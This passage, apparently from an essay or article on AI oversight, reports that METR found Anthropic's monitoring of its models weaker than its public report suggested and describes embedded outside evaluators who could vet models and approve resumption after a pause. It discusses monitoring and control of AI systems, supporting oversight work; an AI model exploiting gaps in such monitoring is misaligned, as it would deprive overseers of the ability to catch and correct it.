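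Better access for outsiders would help. Examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. They could examine a new model before the company uses it and check that promised repairs work. They would come closer to the neutral certifier Carlsmith has in mind if the company also needed their approval to resume after a pause.
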